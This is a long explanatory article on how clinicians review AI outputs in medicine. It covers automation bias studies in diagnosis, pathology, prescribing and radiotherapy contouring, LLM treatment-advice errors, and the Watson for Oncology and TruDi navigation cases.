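Hart's objection would have been just as sound if the woman had had sepsis. The model estimated her risk of one condition, and the protocol turned that estimate into a treatment without anyone checking her kidneys. A sepsis model's accuracy figures don't cover this second step. A safer protocol would trigger an immediate examination after an alert and withhold fluids until a clinician had checked for kidney or heart failure. This takes some time, which matters in sepsis, but Hart saw the catheter just by looking at the patient.

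He also needed a doctor within earshot. A protocol that relies on nurses to catch unsuitable orders should specify whom they can call when a senior colleague disagrees, and let them hold the order until the person they called answers.

### Before acting on an alert

A responder can work through five questions, most of them in a minute or two at the bedside:

1. Are the data right? Check that the readings belong to this patient, and repeat any that look odd.
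2. What set off the alert? A new drop in blood pressure needs a faster response than a score that has been just above the threshold all day. If the screen shows only a number, look at the latest vital signs and blood results.
3. How does the patient look? Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, notes that models don't have information such as how patients walk or answer questions.
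4. Has someone already started treatment? The score may have risen because of a colleague's orders.
5. Is the linked treatment safe for this person? Check for kidney failure, heart failure and allergies before giving fluids or antibiotics.

A responder who finds no sepsis should also decide when to reassess the patient. The revised Epic model's score typically crossed the threshold 2 to 10 hours before patients met the criteria for sepsis, so a patient who seems well may be developing it. If the hospital silences repeat alerts for eight hours, a second warning may not come in time.

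Staff should record an override whenever they do not take an action the hospital expected. A useful entry gives the time, what the responder found, what they did instead and when they will reassess the patient. When an alert requires only a quick look, one click should be enough, because writing explanations for 163 false alarms per 1,000 patients would take time nurses need for care.

The form should have separate fields for the diagnosis and the treatment. Clinicians using TREWS record whether they believe the patient has sepsis, which would not capture a case like Hart's, where a nurse can accept the urgency but refuse the fluids. Staff also need a way to report sepsis they found without an alert, since an override log includes only patients the model flagged.

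## Reviewing an AI diagnosis

A sepsis alert prompts a clinician to examine a patient, while an AI diagnosis names the disease, often with an argument or references to support it. The reviewer then has to judge a finished answer, sometimes before forming their own.

To test whether clinicians reject an AI's wrong diagnoses, researchers need cases with a known answer, wrong AI advice on some of them, and a measure of how well clinicians diagnose such cases without AI. Some of the best-known experiments lack that last measure, so nobody can tell whether a clinician who repeated the AI's mistake was misled or would have made the same mistake alone.

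### Experiments before language models

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research on the subject from several fields, focusing on healthcare. Most studies found that decision support improved performance overall, but researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced.

In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, radiologists were much less accurate when an AI suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller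 but still large among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a larger experiment. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to McKnight's Senior Living, two cases came without AI to establish a baseline, three came with predictions from a standard model, and three came with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation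 with each prediction, an image showing what had influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table shows how much each kind of prediction changed their accuracy.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points, a difference small enough to be chance. Many people had hoped that they would expose a biased model by letting clinicians see that it had relied on something irrelevant. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The data are compatible with a recovery of up to 7 points, so the experiment doesn't prove that explanations are useless,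 but even that recovery would have left part of the harm.

Explanations may add little even when the AI is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

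### A trial with planted errors

An LLM can give its reasons in sentences, which might make a wrong diagnosis easier to check or just more persuasive. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. These physicians should have been well prepared to check an LLM's reasons, because all had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

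Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the ChatGPT-4o recommendations.

The 22 physicians in the control group received recommendations without errors. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, which MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* reproduces, required the errors to be subtle and clinically significant but identifiable by a trained doctor. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

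| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These are averages over all six cases. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would be about 23 points on each of those three. The errors could also have affected the other three cases, because a physician who noticed one bad recommendation might have stopped trusting the good ones.

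Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong recommendations degraded the physicians' performance by inducing automation bias. The trial had no group without AI, so it supports only a weaker claim. Suppose a physician would score 72% alone and 85% with good advice. If she recognised every planted error and worked those cases out herself, she would still score 13 points below the control group on them, even though the advice hadn't misled her. The 14-point difference therefore does not separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. At least part of it is likely to be harm, because biased predictions in Jabbour's experiment pushed clinicians below their own baseline.

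The trial also can't show whether the training helped, since every participant had taken it. Unreliable advice still affected the trained physicians, but untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial had only 22 physicians in each group, all from one country, so the size of the effect could easily be different elsewhere. Qazi's group has since tested whether a warning about unreliable advice improves the result.

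### Answers gained and lost

Recording each doctor's answer before and after the AI's advice shows how many changed their minds, and in which direction. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using a system they built called CORA. To answer a question about skin disease, CORA searches a collection of clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook. If the passages seem insufficient, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to three rounds in total. An LLM then answers from the best passages and lists the ones it used. For this study the researchers chose Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic could run on its own computers.

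Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The questions covered several aspects of dermatology, with extra weight on diagnosis and treatment. Physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, without being told whether the answer was right. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own.

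With CORA's help, the 46 physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Another 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong.

Those totals say little about how well the physicians told good advice from bad, because in 473 of the 736 decisions the physician and CORA were both right from the start. Chanda and colleagues therefore used two measures that leave out such cases:

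- **Relative AI reliance** covers decisions in which the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to CORA's answer. There were 171 such decisions and 110 switches, so relative AI reliance was 110/171, or 64.3%.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers decisions in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the right answer. There were 48 such decisions and the physician kept the right answer in 31, so relative self-reliance was 31/48, or 64.6%.

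A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both measures. One who always follows the software would score 100% on the first and zero on the second, and one who always ignores it would get the reverse scores. The physicians fell well short of perfect but were clearly not following CORA blindly.

Physicians changed 23 of their 521 initially correct answers to wrong ones, a loss of 4%. That rate is low mainly because CORA had agreed with most of the 521 answers. In the 48 decisions in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, 17 correct answers were lost, or 35%. The other six losses came from decisions in which CORA had also given the right answer, so wrong advice cannot explain them. The physicians may have misread something or talked themselves out of a good answer.

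Some of the overall improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. The questions also favoured the software, because Chanda and colleagues used only those for which the search had found enough material, fewer than half of the original set. Each question also came with a short list of possible answers, which clinicians don't have when they see a patient.

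### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Developers often add citations so that clinicians can verify an LLM's answer. In this study, the citations strongly affected when physicians changed their minds.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
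| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer from CORA when they saw no support for it. When a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions (65%). They switched almost as often when CORA's answer was right and seemed supported (77%).

A likely reason is that a passage can concern the right disease without showing which answer is correct. One item in the study concerned two forms of rosacea, a facial skin condition. One form mainly causes redness and visible blood vessels, while the other also causes bumps and pustules. A textbook passage about rosacea in general would match the topic of both answers without proving either. A physician who sees a genuine medical text, with the relevant sentences highlighted as they were in this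 study, may mistake the match for proof. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

Relying on citations was still sensible on average. CORA's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support for it, compared with 65.8% when they did not. The table shows the same pattern across all decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 such decisions with apparent support, and still right in 50 of the 75 without it. The physicians rejected 33 of those 50 right answers, so their 92% resistance to unsupported wrong answers came partly from a general reluctance to switch.

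The fall from 92% to 34.8% is an association and may overstate the citations' effect, because the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated each passage after seeing CORA's answer, so those already half persuaded may have rated it generously. Difficult questions could also produce both the apparent support and the lower percentage, since a wrong answer that closely resembles the right one will be easier to match with plausible passages and more likely to persuade an uncertain physician. The samples are also small, and the 95% confidence intervals run from 17% to 53% with apparent support and from 79% to 100% without it.

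To establish the cause, researchers would have to test both right and wrong answers with passages that prove them, passages that only share their topic, passages that contradict them, and no passages. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar experiment. They also cite a study in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust in LLM answers. Its participants were not medical experts, and it measured their self-reported trust, whereas the dermatology study measured decisions.

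A reviewer can ask whether each passage in the AI's output would fit their own first diagnosis equally well. If it would, it is no reason to switch. A passage deserves more weight if it mentions a finding that the patient has and the reviewer's diagnosis can't explain. Asking this question takes time, and nobody has tested whether it improves decisions.

### Time pressure in pathology

Many reviewers have little time to check an AI diagnosis. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied how a time limit affected 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. One common type of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour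 cells.

The experts first judged 20 images without AI help. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with estimates from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

With AI, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The results look worse when estimates are judged only by whether they fall on the correct side of the 25% threshold. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the expert crossed the threshold to the AI's side, which was correct in 29 cases and wrong in 38.

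Both results can be true because the decision about the test changes only when an estimate crosses the threshold, however far the estimate moves. On average, the experts moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, an effect known as anchoring. An expert who moved halfway from 20% to an AI estimate of 40% would answer 30% and cross the threshold. Another who moved from 90% to 75% would shift further without changing the decision.

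Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful changes by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of 7%, which they note is within the range of 6% to 11% in the review by Goddard and colleagues. However, the 560 include estimates for images on which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The 17 right answers that dermatologists gave up after wrong advice are likewise only 2% of all their decisions, but 35% of those in which wrong advice could have had this effect. Published rates of automation bias are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same kind of denominator.

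Harmful changes were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each case. But the countdown seems to have made them worse, as the mean error in those estimates was 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without. The experts also moved further towards the AI's estimate when time was short. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), their average shift rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference.

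The finding about the size of harmful changes is tentative because there were only 19 in each condition. Some experts would also have crossed the threshold on a second look without any AI, but the study had no second unaided round to measure how many. A ten-second countdown only crudely imitates a working day with too many slides, so time pressure may have a larger or smaller effect in a real laboratory.

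Experts who were more experienced, or more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI. But higher confidence in an AI-assisted estimate was associated with greater reliance on the AI. A hospital therefore should not treat a reviewer's confidence after seeing the AI's answer as evidence that they checked it independently.

### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians who at first accept an AI's wrong classification notice the error when patients do not turn out as predicted. They ran two experiments with physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as hardly sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately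 learned whether the patient had recovered.

The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

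| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled hardly sensitive | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians treated far more of the patients whom the AI had labelled as sensitive than of the others, and they still believed the two groups differed after 60 outcomes had contradicted this. In the second experiment, they also concluded that an ineffective drug worked.

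The physicians' own decisions made the mistake harder to discover. A physician in the second experiment who gave the drug to 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would have seen about 16 of the 23 recover, which suggests that the drug works. About 5 of the 7 untreated patients would have recovered too, which is evidence against the drug, but few physicians would draw a firm conclusion from 7 patients. The more physicians trusted the label, the fewer untreated patients they saw. In both experiments, physicians who gave the drug to more of the "hardly sensitive" patients also rated it as more effective for that group.

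Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have behaved reasonably. They knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. In a real clinic they would also have had the patient's history and their own medical knowledge. These reasons explain the physicians' decisions better than their ratings, because they rated the drug after seeing all the outcomes.

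The experiments provide weaker evidence about trust in AI specifically. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using labels they did not attribute to AI. In the first of the new experiments, physicians who considered the AI reliable were no more likely than other physicians to follow its labels. The pattern may apply to any label physicians see before they decide. Other trials have compared that order with having physicians decide first.

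The result is more worrying for hospitals because the physicians had such favourable conditions. They received 60 clear outcomes, each within seconds of the decision. A doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis may not learn the outcome for months, if ever, because the patient has gone to another clinic or recovered for an unrelated reason.

### How accuracy can rise while errors become harder to catch

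In the dermatology study, the physicians were initially wrong in 215 decisions. CORA was right in 171 of those, so both were wrong in the other 44. CORA was also wrong in 48 decisions that the physicians initially got right, for a total of 92 wrong answers.

| | Decisions | Physician right before advice | Physician right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
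| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

Average accuracy rose because CORA was usually right, so the gain of 104 correct answers in the first row outweighed the loss of 17 in the second. But on the questions CORA got wrong, where a human check mattered most, the physicians did worse with the software than without it. They ended up with the right answer for 31 of CORA's 92 errors, a detection rate of 34%.

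The 17 lost answers are also harder for anyone else to find. A clinic has no answer key, and a disagreement between doctor and software is one of the few visible signs that a case needs a second look. That sign disappears once the doctor switches to the software's answer. A colleague who reads the record later will probably see that the doctor and the AI system agree, perhaps with a citation attached.

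More accurate software can make reviewers less likely to catch the errors that remain. Suppose one system is wrong in 125 of 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 34% of those errors, leaving about 82 uncaught. A better system is wrong in only 50 cases, but its reviewers see errors so rarely that they catch just 20%, leaving 40. Patients as a group are safer with the better system, although a patient it misdiagnoses is less likely to have the error caught. The drop to 20% is assumed for this example, but it is the kind of change that automation complacency would produce.

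A physician who always accepted CORA's answer would have been right on 87.5% of these questions, while the physicians who used their own judgement were right on 82.6%. If the only aim were to answer as many such questions correctly as possible, they should have deferred to CORA more often.

That argument depends on knowing that the software is right more often than the doctor for patients like the one being treated. This was true for questions that the researchers had selected because CORA's library covered them. It may not be true for a patient with a rare disease, an unusual presentation or an error in their record. Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, even though missing a melanoma is much more likely to kill a patient than confusing two forms of rosacea.

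A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool therefore needs results for the cases in which the tool was wrong (the "CORA wrong" row) as well as the total, but it will rarely find them. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of LLMs in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure. They recommend that evaluations report separately on cases in which the clinician and the system disagree, especially those in which the system is wrong. A good system produces few such errors. Of the 736 decisions in the dermatology study, there were only 48 in which wrong advice could lead a physician to abandon a right answer. A trial designed to measure precisely how well physicians resist wrong advice would need many more cases or planted errors.

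## Checking AI treatment advice, doses and surgical guidance

A patient can have the right diagnosis and still get the wrong treatment. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs the case of a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her skin had turned blue and her blood pressure had become unstable. She had since recovered and wanted to continue treatment, with her next dose due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and involving her cancer specialist and an allergist. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction, though it also advised warning her of a high risk that the next reaction would be worse. Both models accepted the diagnosis, so a reviewer who checked only the diagnosis would have passed both plans.

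The drug, the dose, the timing and the follow-up can each be wrong even when the others are right. The man whose weight was stored in the wrong unit would have received the right drug at too high a dose. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article about LLMs in infectious disease, describes a timing error in which a patient with HIV and a cryptococcal infection (a fungal disease) starts HIV treatment too early. The patient needs the HIV drugs, so checking only the choice of drug would not reveal the error.

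Treatment errors are also harder to reverse than diagnostic errors, because a doctor can revise a diagnosis but can't take back a dose of radiation or undo a cut in an artery.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to recommend cancer treatments. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* (Drabiak, 2022) attributes its errors and incorrect recommendations to faulty training data. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported, based on internal IBM documents, that the hospital's doctors had trained the software on invented patients instead of real ones. Watson could learn from these cases which treatments a few specialists preferred, but not how patients fared on them.

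In STAT's best-known example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carried a warning about severe or fatal bleeding. The hospital said it believed this advice came from a test of the system and had not gone to a real patient. STAT did not identify any patient harmed by Watson.

Doctors may still have missed some errors. An oncologist would probably notice if the software recommended a drug that causes bleeding for a patient who is already bleeding. A second-best drug is much harder to notice, because many cancer patients do badly even on the best one, so nobody would have a particular reason to blame the software.

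### LLM advice on real consultations

To measure how often advice from current systems could cause severe harm, Wu and colleagues took 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in ten fields. They changed details so that nobody could identify the patients, then used eight LLMs to help list 4,249 actions a doctor might consider in these cases, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic at a particular dose.

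Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher was an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower was an error of commission. An error counted as potentially severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

The main analysis covered 20 LLMs and four clinical search tools, which look up medical articles or guidelines and base their answers on them. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical search tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any system's advice. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

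These results come from a 2026 revision of the study, which added newer systems. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports figures from the first version, in which the best LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases and GPT-5 made 14.5. Those figures are not directly comparable with the revision's 2.9%, because the first version counts errors and the revision counts cases, and because the 2.9% belongs to a clinical search tool, not a general-purpose LLM. Every model, including the newer ones, did worse when physicians changed details of a case that should have made no difference to the advice.

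The percentages describe the risk if a clinician did exactly what the advice said and nothing else, not how often patients were injured. An LLM graded the answers strictly, often scoring an action as missing if the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a primary care doctor might provide without a reminder. The figures are still the right starting point for reviewers because they show what reviewers need to add to the advice.

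### Why a missing test is harder to see than a wrong drug

If GPT-5.5 had left the referral to an allergist out of its plan for the woman with melanoma, every remaining line would still be correct. A pharmacist who reads "start drug X at 50 mg" can check the drug against the patient's allergies and the dose against the usual range. But a reviewer would have to think of the missing referral without any prompt from the plan. Wu and colleagues warn that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks just like a complete one.

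The doctors in these cases were also badly placed to add the actions that the software missed. They had written to a specialist because they were unsure what to do, so they may well not have thought of those actions either.

The same research included a randomised study of 101 US physicians in internal medicine, family medicine, emergency medicine and general practice. Each wrote plans for six of the cases. For two they could use only conventional resources, for two they could also consult GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any tool. Their plans scored higher on average when they had access to AI.

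Physicians who used GPT-5.4 as an assistant often left out appropriate recommendations it had given them, and they scored lower than the leading LLMs did alone. On average, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the assistant. The scoring also penalized inappropriate actions, so the combined plans would not have scored higher merely by being longer.

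Some of the physicians' omissions may have been deliberate, and a real doctor may know that a patient has already refused a test. But the result suggests that physicians and the software tend to omit different things. Before reading the advice, a reviewer could list the tests, medicines, referrals, counselling and follow-up they expect, then investigate every item missing from either the list or the advice. This takes longer than reading and approving a finished plan. The study didn't test this method or plant any errors, so it can't show how many dangerous recommendations physicians would catch.

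A second LLM can also check the advice for gaps. Wu and colleagues found that this improved the advice if a strong model did the final review, but a poor combination of models could make it worse. Models did 2.6 percentage points better on average when reviewing another model's answer than when reviewing their own, probably because two different models are less likely to miss the same things.

### Correct and incorrect prescribing alerts

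Prescribing software raises alerts to catch errors that might otherwise go unnoticed. The experiment by Lyell and colleagues shows how much correct alerts help and how much incorrect ones hurt.

The 120 medical students in the experiment were in the last two years of their degree. Each prescribed for nine fictional patients, three with no alerts, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect ones. Every patient's list of medicines included a dangerous one, which the correct alerts flagged. The incorrect alerts flagged a safe medicine instead. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and asked them to always check the drug reference, which they could open from the prescribing screen.

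| Share of scenarios | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: student missed the dangerous prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Commission: student dropped a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts cut omission errors by about 41 percentage points but did not significantly change commission errors, which were already rare. Incorrect alerts raised omission errors by about 29 points and commission errors by about 57 points. The paper's abstract reports these differences as "% fewer" or "% more", but they are percentage points, not relative changes.

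The increase in omissions is the more worrying result, because students did worse when the system failed to flag an error than when they had no system. They had the same patient history and drug reference in both cases. Without the system, they knew they had to look for errors themselves, and they still missed half. With the incorrect system, many seem to have taken the missing alert as a sign that the prescription was safe. However, each of these scenarios contained a false alert, which may have distracted students or convinced them that they had already found the problem. The experiment can't separate the effect of the false alert from that of the missing one.

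The table also gives a rough idea of how reliable such software must be to do more good than harm. For every 100 scenarios, the students made about 56 errors of these two kinds with no alerts, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with incorrect ones. If both kinds of error matter equally and students behave the same way however often the system fails, alerts reduce the total number of errors as long as fewer than about one scenario in three has incorrect alerts.

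Experienced prescribers might do better than these students, most of whom rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair. Interruptions and longer cases made no clear difference, but the longer cases were hardly more difficult than the short ones, so the experiment is weak evidence about prescribing on a busy ward. *Black Box Warning* describes a similar problem in a study of practising clinicians, where software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from patients' heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

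### Radiotherapy outlines drawn by AI

A reviewer can at least reject a prescription outright, but when AI draws an outline for radiotherapy, the reviewer has to decide how far to move the line.

Before radiotherapy, staff outline on the patient's scan the area to irradiate and the healthy organs to protect. *Clinical Use of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence-Based Software for Autocontouring* (2023) explains that a bad outline can leave part of the tumour with too little radiation or expose healthy tissue to too much. According to *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (2026), one scan can consist of up to a hundred images, each with its own organ outlines, and the oncologist is responsible for approving them all.

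Software now draws many of these outlines. In *Contouring in transition* (2025), a survey of 163 radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries, about two thirds reported using it routinely. Most said it saved time on organ outlines, and about 41% put the saving at 11 to 20 minutes per patient. Nearly half worried that trainees would learn less anatomy, which would make it harder for them to find the software's mistakes later.

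Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, measured how well physicians correct software-generated outlines of the treatment area in radiotherapy for bladder cancer. Staff scan the patient at every session because the bladder changes shape as it fills. Software transfers the earlier outline to the new scan, and a physician corrects it.

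Thirteen physicians at a German university hospital each corrected outlines for ten treatment sessions. They corrected the outline for each session three times, each time starting from a version made by a different method, without knowing which. Two methods used AI drawings of the bladder and rectum to reshape the old outline, and the third copied it. The researchers then examined 13 sections of the outlines where the two AI-based versions differed by more than 5 mm and a nearby landmark, such as bone, showed the correct position.

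After physicians made corrections, about 70% of the error remained on average, so a line that started 10 mm from the correct position would end up about 7 mm away. The most effective physician left 43% of the error, and the least effective removed none of it overall. In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the version that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards.

In 119 of the 169 comparisons, the physicians corrected the worse outline more than the better one, but usually not enough. This resembles the anchoring of the pathology experts, except that the physicians had no estimate of their own, so they started from the software's outline.

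Physicians with at least two years of experience drawing outlines left about 12 to 13 percentage points less of the error than newer colleagues did. Combining all 13 physicians' corrections into one consensus outline still left about 62% of the error, which was not significantly less than the average physician left. A second reviewer who starts from the same faulty outline is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Drawing a short section of the outline before seeing the software's version might work better, at least near a critical organ, but it would lose some of the time the software saves.

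The effect on treatment was smaller than these figures suggest. The missed areas were typically only 1.4% of the treatment area, and radiotherapy plans add a safety margin around the outline. With a 3 mm margin, 23% of the missed areas would still have received an effective dose below 95% of the intended one after correction, compared with 8% with a 7 mm margin. Wider margins reduce the harm from missed errors but expose more healthy tissue to radiation, which daily redrawing is supposed to prevent. Random errors partly even out over many sessions, but errors that the software repeats each day do not.

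Guberina and colleagues chose places where the software's versions disagreed, all from one hospital, so the 70% figure may not apply to routine outlines. The study shows that an approved outline may still contain most of the software's error, but not whether patients would be better off without the software, because no physician drew the same areas from scratch. Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, also draw attention to automation bias and call for standardised quality assurance.

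### TruDi and live guidance during surgery

The physicians in the bladder study had up to 100 minutes for ten cases, or about ten minutes each, but a surgeon operating inside a patient's head may have only seconds.

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021, when the system had been on the market for about three years, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon selects.

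Before the change, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). After the change, it received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

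Both stroke patients have sued. Erin Ralph had surgery in Texas in June 2022 to widen a sinus opening with a small balloon. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery, one of the main arteries to the brain. Donna Fernihough had a similar operation in May 2023. Her lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the cases are not independent evidence about the software. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them.

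Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI had caused any injury.

Integra is right about the limits of the reports. Their number rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, but if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation would be unchanged. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and publicity about AI may encourage people to report problems they would once have ignored. A report about a device that contains AI may not concern the AI. Reuters found 1,401 reports about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

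These gaps do not show that the software was safe, either. To find out whether it made surgery more dangerous, investigators would need the number of operations before and after the change, and records comparing the instrument's position on the screen with its true position. Clinical trials might have supplied some of this evidence, but the FDA does not require most AI devices to be tested on patients.

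The allegations still illustrate why live guidance is hard to check. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that, according to the surgeon's own records, he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is true and the display was wrong, the surgeon had lost the tool that should have warned him. A navigation screen can look normal even when the position it shows is off by a few millimetres. The surgeon's main independent checks are the feel of the tissue and the view through the endoscope (a thin camera), which bleeding can quickly obscure.

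Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* that developers design surgical AI on the assumption that the surgeon will provide critical oversight. They warn that automation bias can undermine this oversight, especially when the AI's output is plausible but wrong. Surgeons can also misjudge what they see themselves, and Hashimoto and colleagues cite a 2003 report on gallbladder operations in which such errors led surgeons to injure bile ducts.

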